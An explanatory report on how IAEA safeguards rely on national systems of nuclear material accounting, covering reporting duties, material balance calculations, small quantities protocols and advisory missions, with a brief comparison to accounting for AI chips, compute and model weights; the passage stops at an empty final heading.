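# IAEA help for weak national systems of nuclear material accounting, and what a small state would need to account for AI hardware, compute and model weights

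## Why the IAEA depends on national accounts of nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, has promoted civilian uses of nuclear energy since 1957. It also checks, through measures called safeguards, that the material involved does not end up in weapons. Most safeguards follow from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), all of which had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other party gave up the right to such weapons and, under Article III, must accept safeguards on all source and special fissionable material in all its peaceful nuclear activities (IAEA safeguards glossary, 2022).

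Nuclear material means uranium, plutonium and thorium, but not ore. Plutonium, enriched uranium and depleted uranium count whatever their form, purity, use or quantity. Depleted uranium is what remains after an enrichment plant has removed much of the uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. It is cheap and very dense, so it is used in products unrelated to nuclear power. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Guide for States with Small Quantities Protocols* (2013) lists forklift counterweights, ship ballast and the shielding inside cancer-treatment machines.

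A state without nuclear weapons meets its Article III commitment by concluding a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the treaty with the IAEA that puts all of its nuclear material under safeguards. These agreements follow a model text, INFCIRC/153. Its aim is to detect in good time the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material to weapons "or for purposes unknown", and to deter diversion by the risk of early detection. Because the aim includes unknown purposes, the IAEA does not have to find a bomb or prove that anybody meant to build one. It is enough that material is missing and nobody can explain why. Safeguards therefore rely mainly on accounting for material, with seals and cameras in support.

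### The state declares and the IAEA checks

Paragraph 7 of the model agreement requires each state to establish and maintain a system of accounting for and control of its nuclear material. The IAEA then verifies the system's findings, partly through its own measurements and observations. When a committee worked out the model text in 1970, its basic idea, as the IAEA later described it, was that a national organisation in each state would lay the foundations for international safeguards as far as possible. Paragraph 31 applies this idea by requiring the IAEA to make full use of the state's system and avoid unnecessary duplication of its work. Paragraph 32 sets out what the system needs, including measurements of everything that arrives, leaves or goes missing, periodic stocktaking and reports to the IAEA. The accounts are organised by material balance area, a bounded area for which somebody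 accounts for all nuclear material that enters, leaves and remains.

It may seem odd for the IAEA to rely on a government's own accounts, since a government that wanted to divert plutonium could falsify them.

A state might declare false figures, which is why the IAEA also takes independent measurements. But inspectors need a declaration to compare those measurements against. The declaration specifies how many kilograms of material the state has, in what form and in which building, so inspectors can check each detail. Without it, an inspector who finds a drum of uranium oxide learns little more than that the drum exists.

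The IAEA is also too small to compile the accounts itself. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations in 190 states. That averages a little over two per site, which is enough only to test accounts. The IAEA also has no authority over a fuel plant or a hospital, whereas the government can refuse a licence, demand records, levy fines and make arrests.

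The IAEA can work only as efficiently as the national system it relies on. Paragraph 7 reflects this by requiring the IAEA to take due account of the technical effectiveness of the state's system. A discrepancy in good records is a warning sign, but in poor records it could be a theft or a typing error, and someone has to travel to the state to find out which.

### Who answers to whom

A state's national accounting system consists of the laws, people, records and checks it uses to account for and control its nuclear material. IAEA documents call this the State system of accounting for and control of nuclear material (SSAC). The safeguards authority (SRA in the same documents) runs the system and deals with the IAEA. It is usually a national regulator, though in the European Union the European Commission has primary responsibility.

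The other two terms refer to those who hold the material. A facility is a reactor, a fuel or enrichment plant, a separate store, or any other place that customarily uses more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material. Its operator is whoever runs it. The effective kilogram is a weighted unit, so one kilogram of plutonium and ten tonnes of natural uranium each count as one. A location outside facilities is a place that is not a facility and uses one effective kilogram or less, typically a hospital, a workshop or a university laboratory.

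The operator or hospital answers to the safeguards authority, normally through the conditions of a licence, and the authority answers to the IAEA on the state's behalf. The IAEA generally communicates only with the authority, not with the owners of nuclear material. If a factory loses a uranium source, it tells the authority, which must tell the IAEA within 72 hours. If the authority fails to do so, the state has broken its agreement, and the matter can go to the IAEA's Board of Governors, the body of member states that decides how to respond to non-compliance.

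The authority therefore has to be able to enforce its rules when the people it regulates resist. The IAEA wants it to be independent of licensees and of any ministry whose job is to promote nuclear energy or uranium mining. In a state with few locations and little trade in nuclear material, two trained people may be enough, and both may spend most of their time on other work, such as radiation safety. Two is close to the minimum, because one will sometimes be on leave.

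### The small quantities protocol

Full safeguards procedures would be absurd for a country whose entire stock is a few shielded containers. Since the 1970s such states have been able to add a small quantities protocol to their comprehensive agreement, which suspends many of the procedures as long as the state stays under certain limits. It may hold up to ten tonnes of natural uranium, twenty tonnes of depleted uranium, twenty tonnes of thorium, and one kilogram of special fissionable material, meaning plutonium and enriched uranium. (The ten tonnes also cover uranium that is only slightly depleted.)

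The one-kilogram limit applies to a weighted total. Plutonium counts at its full weight. Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more counts as its weight times its enrichment, and uranium enriched to less than that counts as its weight times five times the square of its enrichment. Five kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 per cent would reach the limit, as would eighty kilograms enriched to 5 per cent.

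The IAEA standardised the original version of the protocol in 1974. In 2005 the Board of Governors decided that that version was a weakness in the safeguards system and approved a revised text. The IAEA compares the duties under the two versions.

| Duty | Original text (1974) | Revised text (2005) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a national accounting system | Yes | Yes |
| Report imports and exports at least once a year | Yes | Yes |
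| Send an initial report on all nuclear material | Suspended | Within 30 days after the end of the month in which the protocol takes effect |
| Keep the IAEA informed about locations outside facilities | Suspended | Yes |
| Give notice of a new facility | At least 180 days before nuclear material enters it | As soon as the state decides to build or authorise it |
| Admit inspectors | Suspended | Yes, for ad hoc and special inspections |

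The first row is the one that matters most for a small state. Neither version suspends the duty to keep a national accounting system.

A state may use the original text only while it holds very little nuclear material, but it does not have to report its holdings and the IAEA may not inspect them. The IAEA therefore has to take the government's word that the state is eligible. The rule on new facilities is nearly as loose, because a country can plan and build a reactor without giving the IAEA its design information until six months before the fuel is loaded.

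For many years the IAEA nevertheless drew annual conclusions about these states while it pressed them to replace the old text. In September 2020 Rafael Grossi, the Director General, wrote to the 31 states that still had it and warned them that these conclusions were getting harder to justify. The IAEA has since stopped drawing them. In the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the Director General explains that the IAEA has no initial report from these states and no right to verify, and that a long time has passed since the Board offered a remedy. The IAEA has no basis for a finding about these states, good or bad, so the lack of a conclusion is not an accusation.

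### Correct declarations and complete ones

A declaration is correct if everything it lists is present in the stated amounts and places, and complete if it leaves nothing out. An inspector can check correctness by going through the list, but completeness is much harder to check because anything left out may be in a place the list doesn't mention.

The difference became clear in 1991, when it emerged that Iraq had built an undeclared nuclear programme alongside the declared one that inspectors had been visiting. The main legal response was the additional protocol, whose model text the Board approved in 1997. A state that concludes one also tells the IAEA about activities such as uranium mining, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture and export of specialised equipment. Inspectors gain access to more places. During an inspection they can ask to see any other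 part of the same site at two hours' notice, and they can wipe surfaces with cotton cloths to pick up traces of undeclared material.

The IAEA says that only a comprehensive agreement together with an additional protocol gives it enough information and access for credible assurance on both counts, and the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* repeats this. The figures below show the position at 30 June 2025. They come from the IAEA, except the number of comprehensive agreements, which is the total minus the eight states with other kinds of agreement.

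| Instrument in force | States |
|---|---|
| Any safeguards agreement | 191 |
| Comprehensive safeguards agreement | 183 |
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol | 138 |
| Small quantities protocol, revised text | 86 |
| Small quantities protocol, original text | 13 |
| NPT parties still without the comprehensive agreement they owe | 3 |

The eight others are the five nuclear-weapon states, which accept safeguards voluntarily on selected facilities, and India, Israel and Pakistan, whose agreements cover only particular items. Guinea and Somalia each brought a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol into force in 2026, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c): Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026), so Equatorial Guinea is now the only state that belongs in the last row.

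More than half of the states with comprehensive agreements (99 of 183) have either kind of small quantities protocol. A typical country in this system has a handful of items and a part-time official.

The conclusions the IAEA will draw about a state depend on which of these instruments the state has. For 2025 it found that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 75 states, which it calls the broader conclusion. Its evaluation was still open in another 63 states with both instruments in force, so the additional protocol makes the broader conclusion possible but does not guarantee it. For 2024, 61 states were in that position, and the IAEA concluded only that their *declared* material remained in peaceful use. It reached the same conclusion for 31 states without an additional protocol, and it drew no conclusion for 15 states with the original small quantities protocol.

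### A state with a hospital, a university and no reactor

A hypothetical country has one cancer hospital and one university. The hospital treats patients with a Theratron 1000, a machine that aims radiation from a cobalt source. Its shielding contains about 105 kilograms of depleted uranium, according to the manufacturer's specifications, which the IAEA reproduces. The university's electron microscope laboratory has a bottle of stain containing 50 grams of uranium, and the physics department owns an old neutron source that contains a few grams of plutonium.

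All of this is far below the limits. The hospital machine uses about 0.5% of the depleted uranium allowance, and nobody will make a bomb from it, so the need for accounts is not obvious.

The IAEA depends on national accounts because each government has to tell it what nuclear material the country holds, and a government without an accounting system may not know. The radiation safety office may well list the cobalt in a hospital's radiotherapy machine in its register of radioactive sources, but the nuclear material is the uranium shielding around the cobalt. An official who looks only for reactors and fuel will find none and, in good faith, wrongly declare "no nuclear material" on the initial report. If the country has the revised protocol, an inspector may one day walk into the radiotherapy department and find 105 kilograms of undeclared uranium. At that point the IAEA could not tell whether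 the state had overlooked the uranium or concealed it. Or the hospital may buy a new machine and a scrap dealer may ship the old one abroad, in which case the state has exported nuclear material without reporting it, and no one can say where it went.

The state can fix this in a few modest steps. A law names the authority, which then goes through its register of radioactive sources, asks which machines have uranium shielding, and writes to the university's laboratories. Each licence then names a person who keeps the count and reports any change. Some forgotten material will still turn up late, but the IAEA's guidance treats this as common, and the state need only send an updated report. Above all, someone in the government must be able to answer the IAEA's questions and show an inspector where the answers came from.

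### The same question for AI hardware

AI accelerators are chips designed for the calculations that train and run AI models. Compute is the amount of calculation these chips perform, measured in operations or accelerator-hours. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them can run it. If governments agreed on limits or reporting for any of the three, each would have to vouch for what is on its territory, including a small state whose only large data centre belongs to a foreign company. Its officials would start in roughly the same position as the radiation safety office in the example, because other people bought what is there for their own purposes and no ministry has ever had a reason to count it.

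## How a state keeps its nuclear accounts and reports them

Nuclear accounting follows a cycle that usually takes about a year. The holder counts the material, records everything that arrives or leaves, counts again and compares the new count with the records. The safeguards authority checks the result and sends it to the IAEA. The legal duties come from the IAEA's model agreement, *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, and most of the practical instructions come from its *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008).

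### Accounting and control

The official name of a national system mentions both accounting and control. Accounting means knowing what material the country has, how much, where it is, and what has changed since the last count. Control is the authority's power over the people who hold the material, including the power to refuse a licence, stop a shipment, send an inspector or take a company to court.

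In the handbook, the IAEA compares a nuclear operator with a bank. A vault keeps robbers out but does little to stop an employee who has the key. The bank's accounts can reveal a loss however it happened, including theft by an employee, because they compare the money that should be there with the money that is there. But they reveal a theft only after it happens, and prevent one only if the thief expects somebody to notice. Accounts therefore matter more for material that many people handle every day than for material in a safe that nobody opens.

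A state can have either accounting or control without the other. An authority with perfect records but no right of entry can learn that a drum is missing but can't go in to look for it. Without records, even an authority with inspectors and police powers doesn't know which building to search.

### Licences and boundaries

A state has to control nuclear material before it can account for it, because if anyone may own uranium, the state has no list of owners. The law must forbid people to possess, use, transfer, import or export nuclear material without a licence. Each licence specifies the categories and maximum quantities of material the holder may have, and the records and reports required. Some actions need approval beforehand, such as exporting material, moving it to waste, or blending uranium to an enrichment of 20 per cent or more. Some countries write every detail into the licence,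 while others set general requirements and let the applicant propose how to meet them. The IAEA sees no evidence that either approach is better.

If the authority misses a holder, nothing in the country's own accounts will look wrong, because an unlicensed holder sends no reports. The omission usually has to be found through other countries' records. The IAEA compares states' reported exports with other states' reported imports, and twice a year it sends each state the results with a request for follow-up. If a supplier country has reported shipping 100 kg of depleted uranium to a state that has reported no imports, that state will have to find out who received it.

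The state next draws its material balance areas. It reports to the IAEA any nuclear material that crosses an area's boundary, but not ordinary movements inside the area. Each boundary therefore has to run where somebody can measure or count the material passing through, at places the IAEA calls key measurement points. Most facilities are a single area. The state's hospitals, university laboratories and workshops can share one catch-all area, in which each site is usually its own key measurement point.

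For a plant that works with loose powder, the IAEA suggests three accounting areas: a store for incoming material, the process itself, and a store for finished products. The finished products need only counting, and any disagreement with the supplier about weight affects only the incoming store's account. Measurement error from the process is kept separate from both stores, so tonnes of stored material cannot hide a small loss.

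A shortage in one area that matches a surplus in another is a sign of a badly placed boundary. If a kilogram moves between areas without a record, the accounts will show a kilogram missing from the area it left and an extra kilogram in the area it reached.

### The first count

The first count produces the initial report, which covers all nuclear material under safeguards in the country on the last day of the month in which the agreement takes effect. The state must send the report within 30 days of the end of that month.

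The report must include material in non-nuclear use, such as depleted-uranium shielding, and material in stored waste. A state that sees no point in accounting for shielding can ask the IAEA to exempt it, but must declare it first. The authority should still keep exempt material on its own list. Exemptions have quantity limits, and safeguards apply again if anyone stores or processes exempt material together with safeguarded material.

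Officials can easily make two mistakes with uranium shielding. They may copy the weight of the whole container from its label when the accounts need the weight of the uranium alone, or they may miss the container altogether. If a missed container turns up between stocktakings, the authority reports an "accidental gain". If it turns up during one, the count exceeds the amount in the books. Either way, the IAEA will ask where the material came from.

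Deliberate omission is much harder to find. *The IAEA and its Safeguards System* (Zahradnik, 2011), a set of IAEA training slides, lists as one limit of the model agreement that it does not prevent a state from under-declaring its initial inventory. If a state leaves the same ten kilograms out of both its opening and closing inventories, its accounts still balance.

### Categories and significant quantities

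The accounts record plutonium, enriched uranium, natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium separately, because a kilogram of one can matter thousands of times more than a kilogram of another. The IAEA compares them using the significant quantity, the approximate amount of a material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. This amount allows for losses in manufacture, so it differs from the critical mass, the minimum that will sustain a chain reaction.

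| Material | Significant quantity | Unit in the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | Grams |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg | Grams |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Grams of uranium and grams of uranium-235 |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | Grams of uranium and grams of uranium-235 |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | Kilograms |
| Depleted uranium | 20 tonnes | Kilograms |
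| Thorium | 20 tonnes | Kilograms |

The last three figures equal the limits in the small quantities protocol, so a state with that protocol may hold at most one significant quantity of each.

The speed of detection matters too. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in seven to ten days, plutonium in spent fuel in one to three months, and low enriched uranium in three to twelve months. Zahradnik gave matching targets for detecting a diversion: one month for unirradiated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in irradiated fuel, and twelve months for everything else.

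Recording material in the wrong category creates two errors. If a clerk enters 50 kg of depleted uranium as natural uranium, the next stocktaking will show 50 kg too little natural uranium and 50 kg too much depleted uranium. Equal and opposite discrepancies nearly always result from a clerical mistake.

### Recording receipts and shipments

Suppose a reactor operator applies for a permit to import fuel. The authority approves the import and notifies the IAEA in advance. When the fuel arrives, the operator records the change on a form and updates its ledger and its list of items. The authority may audit these entries, and then sends the IAEA an inventory change report, due within 30 days after the end of the month in which the change happened.

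The report lists each batch separately, with its name, weight, composition, date, sender and receiver. A batch is any portion of material that a single set of measurements describes, so it may be one fuel element or twenty identical drums. Short codes give the reason for the change, such as RF for an import or SF for an export.

The IAEA's handbook includes a sample ledger for a power reactor, covering the enriched uranium in its fuel from August 1994 to October 1995.

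| Entry | Fuel items | Uranium (tonnes) | Uranium-235 (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stocktaking | 702 | 124.358 | 2,650.9 |
| Exported, March | −70 | −12.444 | −126.2 |
| Received, April | +100 | +17.173 | +520.8 |
| Sent elsewhere in the country, June | −34 | −6.056 | −63.4 |
| Exported, July | −70 | −12.484 | −136.1 |
| Used up in the reactor | 0 | −0.682 | −375.1 |
| Closing balance | 628 | 109.865 | 2,470.9 |

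In the last change, the reactor used up 682 kg of uranium, including 375 kg of uranium-235, but no items moved and the count stayed at 628. Operators calculate this loss because nobody can weigh the uranium inside a sealed fuel rod. They also calculate the plutonium that the reactor makes and enter it in a separate ledger. The 70 items exported in March contained 101.6 kg of plutonium, more than twelve significant quantities, none of which appears in the uranium ledger.

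Errors in these entries show up at the next count. The count will be lower than the books if the operator forgot to record a shipment, and higher if the operator forgot a receipt or entered a shipment twice. To trace such a mistake, an inspector needs to be able to follow every ledger entry back to a delivery note or weighing record. The model agreement requires states to have these records kept for at least five years.

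### When the sender and the receiver disagree

Two sites that weigh the same drum rarely get exactly the same result. In an IAEA example, the sender declares 100 kg for a drum of uranium oxide and the receiver measures 95 kg, so the shipper/receiver difference is 5 kg.

The receiver first records the drum at the sender's figure of 100 kg. It then reports the 5 kg as an adjustment, dated to the day it established the difference. The sender's export and the receiver's import therefore agree, and the difference appears on a separate line. If the receiver simply entered 95 kg, neither set of books would record the discrepancy. The IAEA counts such differences among the places where a diverter might hide material.

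The authority should set a limit above which the operator has to investigate. Power reactors seldom face the problem, because they accept the fuel manufacturer's figures.

### Taking stock

At the end of the period the operator takes a physical inventory, in which staff go and look at the material. They stop movements, line up containers so that each can be reached, and put a coloured label on each item as they count it so that nobody counts it twice. The IAEA advises having different people write and check the lists. Its inspectors can begin their own verification the next day.

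The result is the physical inventory listing, which gives the location, weight and description of every batch present at midnight on the day of the stocktaking. If an area is empty, the state still sends a listing with no batches in it, so that the IAEA can tell an empty area from a forgotten report.

The worst failure at this stage is to copy the list from the ledger, because the count then agrees with the books whatever has happened to the material. At a plant that handles powder, an inspector should be suspicious if the closing inventory matches the books to the gram every year, because real measurements vary.

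An operator that wants to cheat can also borrow material from another site for the day. An authority can make this harder by counting both sites at the same time.

### Closing the balance on bulk material

To close the balance, the operator calculates the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

Receipts here include every increase and shipments include every decrease, such as the uranium a reactor uses up. The result is positive if the count found less material than it should have, and negative if it found more.

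The meaning of the balance depends on the form of the material. A reactor or a fuel store keeps it as separate objects that nobody opens, so the accountant counts them and checks their identity numbers. The IAEA calls this an item facility and expects the balance to be exactly zero. Plants that enrich uranium, make fuel or reprocess it handle powder, gas or liquid, which they have to weigh, sample and analyse. Because every measurement has a small error, their balance will almost never be zero.

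Take a plant that presses uranium powder into fuel pellets. It opens with 100.0 kg, receives 20.0 kg, ships 30.0 kg and finds 89.6 kg at the end:

100.0 + 20.0 − 30.0 − 89.6 = 0.4 kg

By the books there should be 90.0 kg, so 0.4 kg is unaccounted for. The operator combines the errors in all four figures to get a standard deviation of 0.3 kg. If nothing has gone missing and the errors follow a bell curve, a gap of at least 0.4 kg in either direction will appear in about 18 per cent of balances. An authority that treated such a gap as proof of theft would regularly accuse honest operators.

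The same figures don't prove that the material is all there. With an uncertainty of 0.3 kg, the 95 per cent range for the true difference runs from a gain of about 0.2 kg to a loss of about 1.0 kg. The authority should conclude that measurement error alone could explain the gap, but that a small loss is also possible. It should accept the report, record the 0.4 kg and ask the operator some questions.

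The 20.0 kg receipt may be the supplier's figure. If the plant's own scale showed 19.8 kg, 0.2 kg should be recorded as shipper/receiver difference, and the material unaccounted for falls to 0.2 kg. Powder may also have stuck to the equipment or left in waste whose contents were poorly estimated.

The authority should also check what the 0.3 kg represents. If it is a 95 per cent limit, the standard deviation is about 0.15 kg and the gap is 2.7 times that. Measurement error alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a hundred balances, so the authority should start an investigation.

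An operator could also make a loss look harmless by exaggerating the uncertainty in its measurements. The IAEA therefore publishes the uncertainty it expects for each type of plant, from 0.2 per cent for uranium enrichment and 0.3 per cent for making uranium fuel up to 1 per cent for plutonium reprocessing and 25 per cent for a waste store. For a fuel plant with an inventory of 100 kg, an uncertainty of 0.3 kg is normal, so a claim of 3 kg would be ten times too high.

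Later balances also help. Four consecutive gaps of 0.4 kg add up to 1.6 kg, while four independent errors of 0.3 kg combine to only 0.6 kg. Such a run suggests either a scale that is always wrong in the same direction or someone taking a little at a time, and recalibrating the scale is a cheap first step in finding out which.

How much effort the authority spends should depend on the material. The uranium-235 in 0.4 kg of uranium enriched to 4 per cent weighs 16 grams, a tiny fraction of the 75 kg that makes a significant quantity. The same mass of plutonium would be a twentieth of a significant quantity.

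Measurement uncertainty limits what even good bookkeeping can detect at large plants. At a reprocessing plant that handles 800 kg of plutonium a year, an uncertainty of 1 per cent is 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. Someone could take enough for a bomb without making the annual balance look unusual. Such plants can close balances more often, using running data on each item, and the IAEA adds cameras and seals.

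### One research reactor and some shielding

Most small states will never have to do these statistics. Imagine one with a single research reactor and a little depleted uranium. The reactor opens the year with 48 fuel elements, each containing about 2 kg of uranium enriched to just under 20 per cent. During the year it receives 4 new elements and returns 8 spent ones to the country that supplied them:

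48 + 4 − 8 − 44 = 0

The count should find 44 elements, and the staff should also check each identity number, since a thief could leave a dummy in place of a real element. The reported weights change as the reactor uses up uranium, but they are calculated and do not affect the count.

If the staff find only 43, measurement error cannot explain the gap, because they are counting whole elements. The missing element holds a little under 400 grams of uranium-235, about half a per cent of a significant quantity, but the operator still has to explain its absence. The shipment abroad may have contained nine elements, in which case the supplier country's import report will show nine. Or a laboratory elsewhere in the country may have borrowed one without a transfer form. If neither explanation holds, the state may have lost nuclear material and has to consider sending a special report to the IAEA.

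The depleted uranium consists of 105 kg in a hospital's radiotherapy machine and 40 kg in each of two transport containers. The books show 185 kg, but this year's count is 145 kg. The authority learns by telephone that one container left the country in spring with an old radioactive source inside. The company had a transport permit for the source, but nobody realised that the container was itself an export of uranium. The authority files a late inventory change report for the export, with a note of explanation, and the books match the count again.

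Forty kilograms of depleted uranium is 0.2 per cent of a significant quantity, so the loss is harmless. The authority should worry more that the customs service and the radiation safety office let nuclear material leave the country without telling it. It can solve this with a control measure, by making its own approval a condition of the transport permit, whereas better bookkeeping would only have helped it find the gap sooner.

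Item accounting is also the natural starting point for AI accelerators, which are separate objects with serial numbers.

### Checking the operator's figures

The authority should check what operators send before forwarding it, because the IAEA will not inspect often enough to catch every mistake. The model agreement allows at most one routine inspection a year at a facility with five effective kilograms or less, and the research reactor above has fewer than four.

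The IAEA recommends that national inspectors trace entries from the ledger back to the delivery notes and from the notes to the ledger. The first check exposes entries for material that never arrived, and the second exposes material that arrived without an entry. Inspectors should also watch the stocktaking, take some of their own measurements, and compare several years of discrepancies, waste and accidental losses. An operator can hide the removal of material by overstating its waste, and a steady rise in reported waste may be the only sign.

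When the inspectors find a fault, the authority needs the power to order a recount, set a deadline for correcting the records, or suspend the licence. If it can only ask for changes, the same fault is likely to be there the next year.

### What goes to the IAEA, and how

After the stocktaking, the state sends a material balance report for each area, along with the physical inventory listing. The report sets out the whole calculation for each category of material.

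| Report | Contents | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Initial report | All nuclear material under safeguards in the state | 30 days after the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect |
| Inventory change report | Each batch that entered, left or changed, with weight, date, sender and receiver | 30 days after the end of the month of the change |
| Physical inventory listing | Every batch present at the stocktaking, with location, weight and description | Together with the material balance report |
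| Material balance report | Opening inventory, increases, decreases, book inventory, shipper/receiver differences, closing inventory and material unaccounted for | 30 days after the stocktaking |
| Special report | A possible loss above an agreed limit, or damage to containment that makes removal possible | Without delay |

The reports follow a standard format called Code 10, which each state agrees with the IAEA. Four-character codes describe the material. BQ2F, for example, stands for fresh, complete fuel elements of uranium dioxide in a shipping or storage container. Unless the state and the IAEA arrange otherwise, the reports must be in English, French, Russian or Spanish.

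National authorities send these reports and declarations to the IAEA, and receive its messages, through a secure website called the State Declarations Portal. The operator still sends its data to the authority, which checks them before an official uploads the finished file. With the portal, a small office does not need couriers or encrypted emails, and its correspondence stays in one place when the only trained official leaves. However, the portal does not check whether anyone counted the containers, so a correctly formatted report with the wrong weight will still go through.

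The IAEA keeps its own accounts from these reports and sends the state a statement of them every six months. If a report is late or missing, the IAEA's book inventory in that statement will differ from the operator's ledger. The state can correct an old entry, but the correction has to identify the entry it replaces, and the IAEA keeps a record of every change.

Poor accounts can also lead to more inspection. Under the model agreement, the IAEA decides how often and how thoroughly to inspect a state based partly on how promptly the state reports, how well its figures match the inspectors' own, and how independent its national accounting system is from the operators.

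### With a small quantities protocol

A state with a small quantities protocol does not have to send the regular inventory change and material balance reports. Under the revised text of the protocol, it must still send, among other things, an initial report, a yearly report on imports and exports, and a special report if it may have lost nuclear material.

The IAEA will not ask such a state for an annual balance, but the national authority should calculate one anyway. The state has to stay below the protocol's limits, and its officials cannot know that it does without an opening figure, a list of imports and exports, and a new count. For the country with one hospital and one university, this takes a few days. An official sends each holder last year's list, asks for corrections, and visits at least one holder to look at the items.

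Suppose the hospital buys a new radiotherapy machine containing 90 kg of depleted uranium and sends the old one, containing 105 kg, back to the manufacturer. The state's annual report needs to list both movements in full, with their dates and the other country's name. The manufacturer's country will report an export of 90 kg and an import of 105 kg, and the IAEA could match neither figure if the state reported only its net decrease of 15 kg.

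If the government later decides to build a research reactor, the suspension under the revised text ends with that decision, even though the first fuel may be years away. The authority then needs a trained accountant and the full reporting cycle, starting with the material the hospital and the university already hold.

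## How an IAEA advisory mission reviews a national system

Any state with a safeguards agreement, including one with no significant nuclear activities, can ask the IAEA to send a team to examine its nuclear material accounts. The IAEA has offered this service, called the IAEA Safeguards and SSAC Advisory Service (ISSAS), since 2004. IAEA staff and outside experts read the country's laws, talk to its officials, visit some of the places that hold nuclear material and write a report with advice.

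The *IAEA Safeguards and SSAC Advisory Service (ISSAS) Guidelines* (IAEA, 2021) set out the procedure for an advisory mission and replaced the IAEA's *ISSAS guidelines* (2005). The 2005 edition provided for two to six reviewers, who prepared by reading the state's laws and procedures. The 2021 edition provides for four to seven reviewers and adds a self-assessment, in which the state first judges its own system against the reviewers' criteria.

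### From the request to the final report

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| About a year before the mission | The government sends its request |
| Six to nine months before | Preparatory meeting of two or three days, usually in the country |
| At least two months before | The state sends its self-assessment, laws and procedures, in English |
| The mission | Four to seven reviewers work in the country for three to seven working days |
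| About one month after | The state receives a draft report |
| Within a month of receiving the draft | The state sends corrections |
| Within three months after the mission | The IAEA issues the final report with an action plan |
| Two to four years after | A follow-up mission, if the state asks for one |

A state can first enquire by email, according to the IAEA's web page on the service. The formal request has to come from a suitably senior level of government, and the head of the IAEA's Department of Safeguards has to approve the mission.

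At the preparatory meeting, the team leader and a coordinator meet with the managers of the safeguards authority and with other ministries involved in the system. They agree on the dates, the scope, the sites to visit and the information that must stay confidential. The authority also names an official to answer the reviewers' questions in each area. Paperwork takes up most of the following months, and a state that has to translate its laws into English needs more time.

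In the self-assessment, the state takes three or four pages per review area to describe how it meets each condition. It lists the gaps it has found and what it is doing about them, including the money and staff it has committed. This comes to about 20 pages for the six areas that every full review covers. The state also sends a typical licence, a description of how it reports to the IAEA, and an overview of its staff and their training.

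Reviewers compare a country's documents with what they hear and see during the mission. Suppose a written procedure requires the country's hospital to tell the authority about any change in its uranium shielding. The reviewers read the procedure before they travel, ask the official in charge how many such notices came in last year, and then ask the person at the hospital what she would do if the radiotherapy machine were replaced. If she has never heard of the rule, it has not been put into practice. The IAEA tells reviewers to treat interviews as an exchange of views and "not an interrogation". The mission report does not attribute opinions to individuals, so a junior accountant can contradict a ministry without being named.

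Four reviewers working for three days have 12 person-days, and seven reviewers working for seven days have 49. Neither is enough to learn from scratch how a country's system works, so the team relies heavily on the papers it received in advance.

The mission ends with an exit meeting, where the team presents its preliminary findings and the authority can comment. An authority that disagrees with the advice should say so there, because the IAEA accepts only factual corrections to the draft report. For example, the authority can correct the number of national inspectors in the draft, but it can no longer object to a recommendation to hire two more. A state that wants a different arrangement for comments can raise it at the preparatory meeting.

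### The six review areas

For each area, the guidelines give one or more conditions that the state has to show it meets, a list of documents and some sample questions. The IAEA tells reviewers to use the questions to understand how the system works, and warns against treating them as a yes-or-no checklist.

The review begins with the legal framework. National law must set up the accounting system and name an independent safeguards authority with enough power and money to run it. Reviewers ask whether the authority's inspectors may enter a nuclear facility at any time, whether anything prevents regular updates to the regulations, and whether the authority's budget has kept pace with inflation and the growth of the industry. An authority whose budget has fallen behind may still have all its legal powers but be unable to afford the staff to use them.

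Accounting and reporting is by far the longest area, with twelve topics ranging from categories of material to international transfers. The authority must have set requirements for all of them, so that the IAEA can establish in good time whether anybody has diverted material. On material unaccounted for, reviewers ask whether the authority has set a limit, which document contains it, and what an operator must do when a balance exceeds it. Most of the other questions in this area are also about whether a rule exists, which law requires it and where to find it. A state with well-drafted regulations could answer nearly all of them even if nobody followed the regulations. Only a few questions are about practice, such as whether operators customarily follow the rules for measuring what they receive, ship and lose.

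Much of this area hardly applies to a country with one hospital and one university, because nobody there handles loose powder. Reviewers there would do better to spend their time on the list of holders and on imports and exports.

The state must have named an authority to control imports and exports. If this is not the safeguards authority, the two must keep in contact. Reviewers ask how government bodies divide the work, what arrangements link the two authorities, and how the state reports trade under its additional protocol, if it has one. A state whose customs service had let a uranium container leave on a transport permit alone would struggle to answer the second question.

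The authority needs an information system to record and process operators' reports and prepare the reports the state must send to the IAEA. The mission checks whether the authority keeps a record of all nuclear material, with its type, amount and location, and of the people responsible, and whether it audits the operators' records. The guidelines do not prescribe any software, so a small state could probably meet this condition with a well-kept spreadsheet.

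For national inspections, the authority must follow up every finding systematically and enforce the conditions of its licences. It must also make sure that each site's accounting staff are qualified. Reviewers ask who analyses the inspection reports, whether a specific problem leads to an extra inspection, and which penalties the authority can use, from a warning letter to withdrawal of the licence.

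The last area covers resources, recruitment and training, but its formal condition is only that the state must help operators get technical assistance with their accounts, from abroad if necessary. The questions cover how the state organises training for the people who keep the accounts, what research it does to improve safeguards, and how it gets equipment through customs quickly. Reviewers learn about the safeguards authority's own staffing mostly from the legal questions and the documents sent in advance.

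A separate module applies to each site the team visits. Reviewers ask who is in charge of safeguards there, who that person reports to, and how the organisation keeps its knowledge of the rules. The last question matters at a university where one technician has looked after the uranium for 20 years and is about to retire.

### Recommendations, suggestions and good practices

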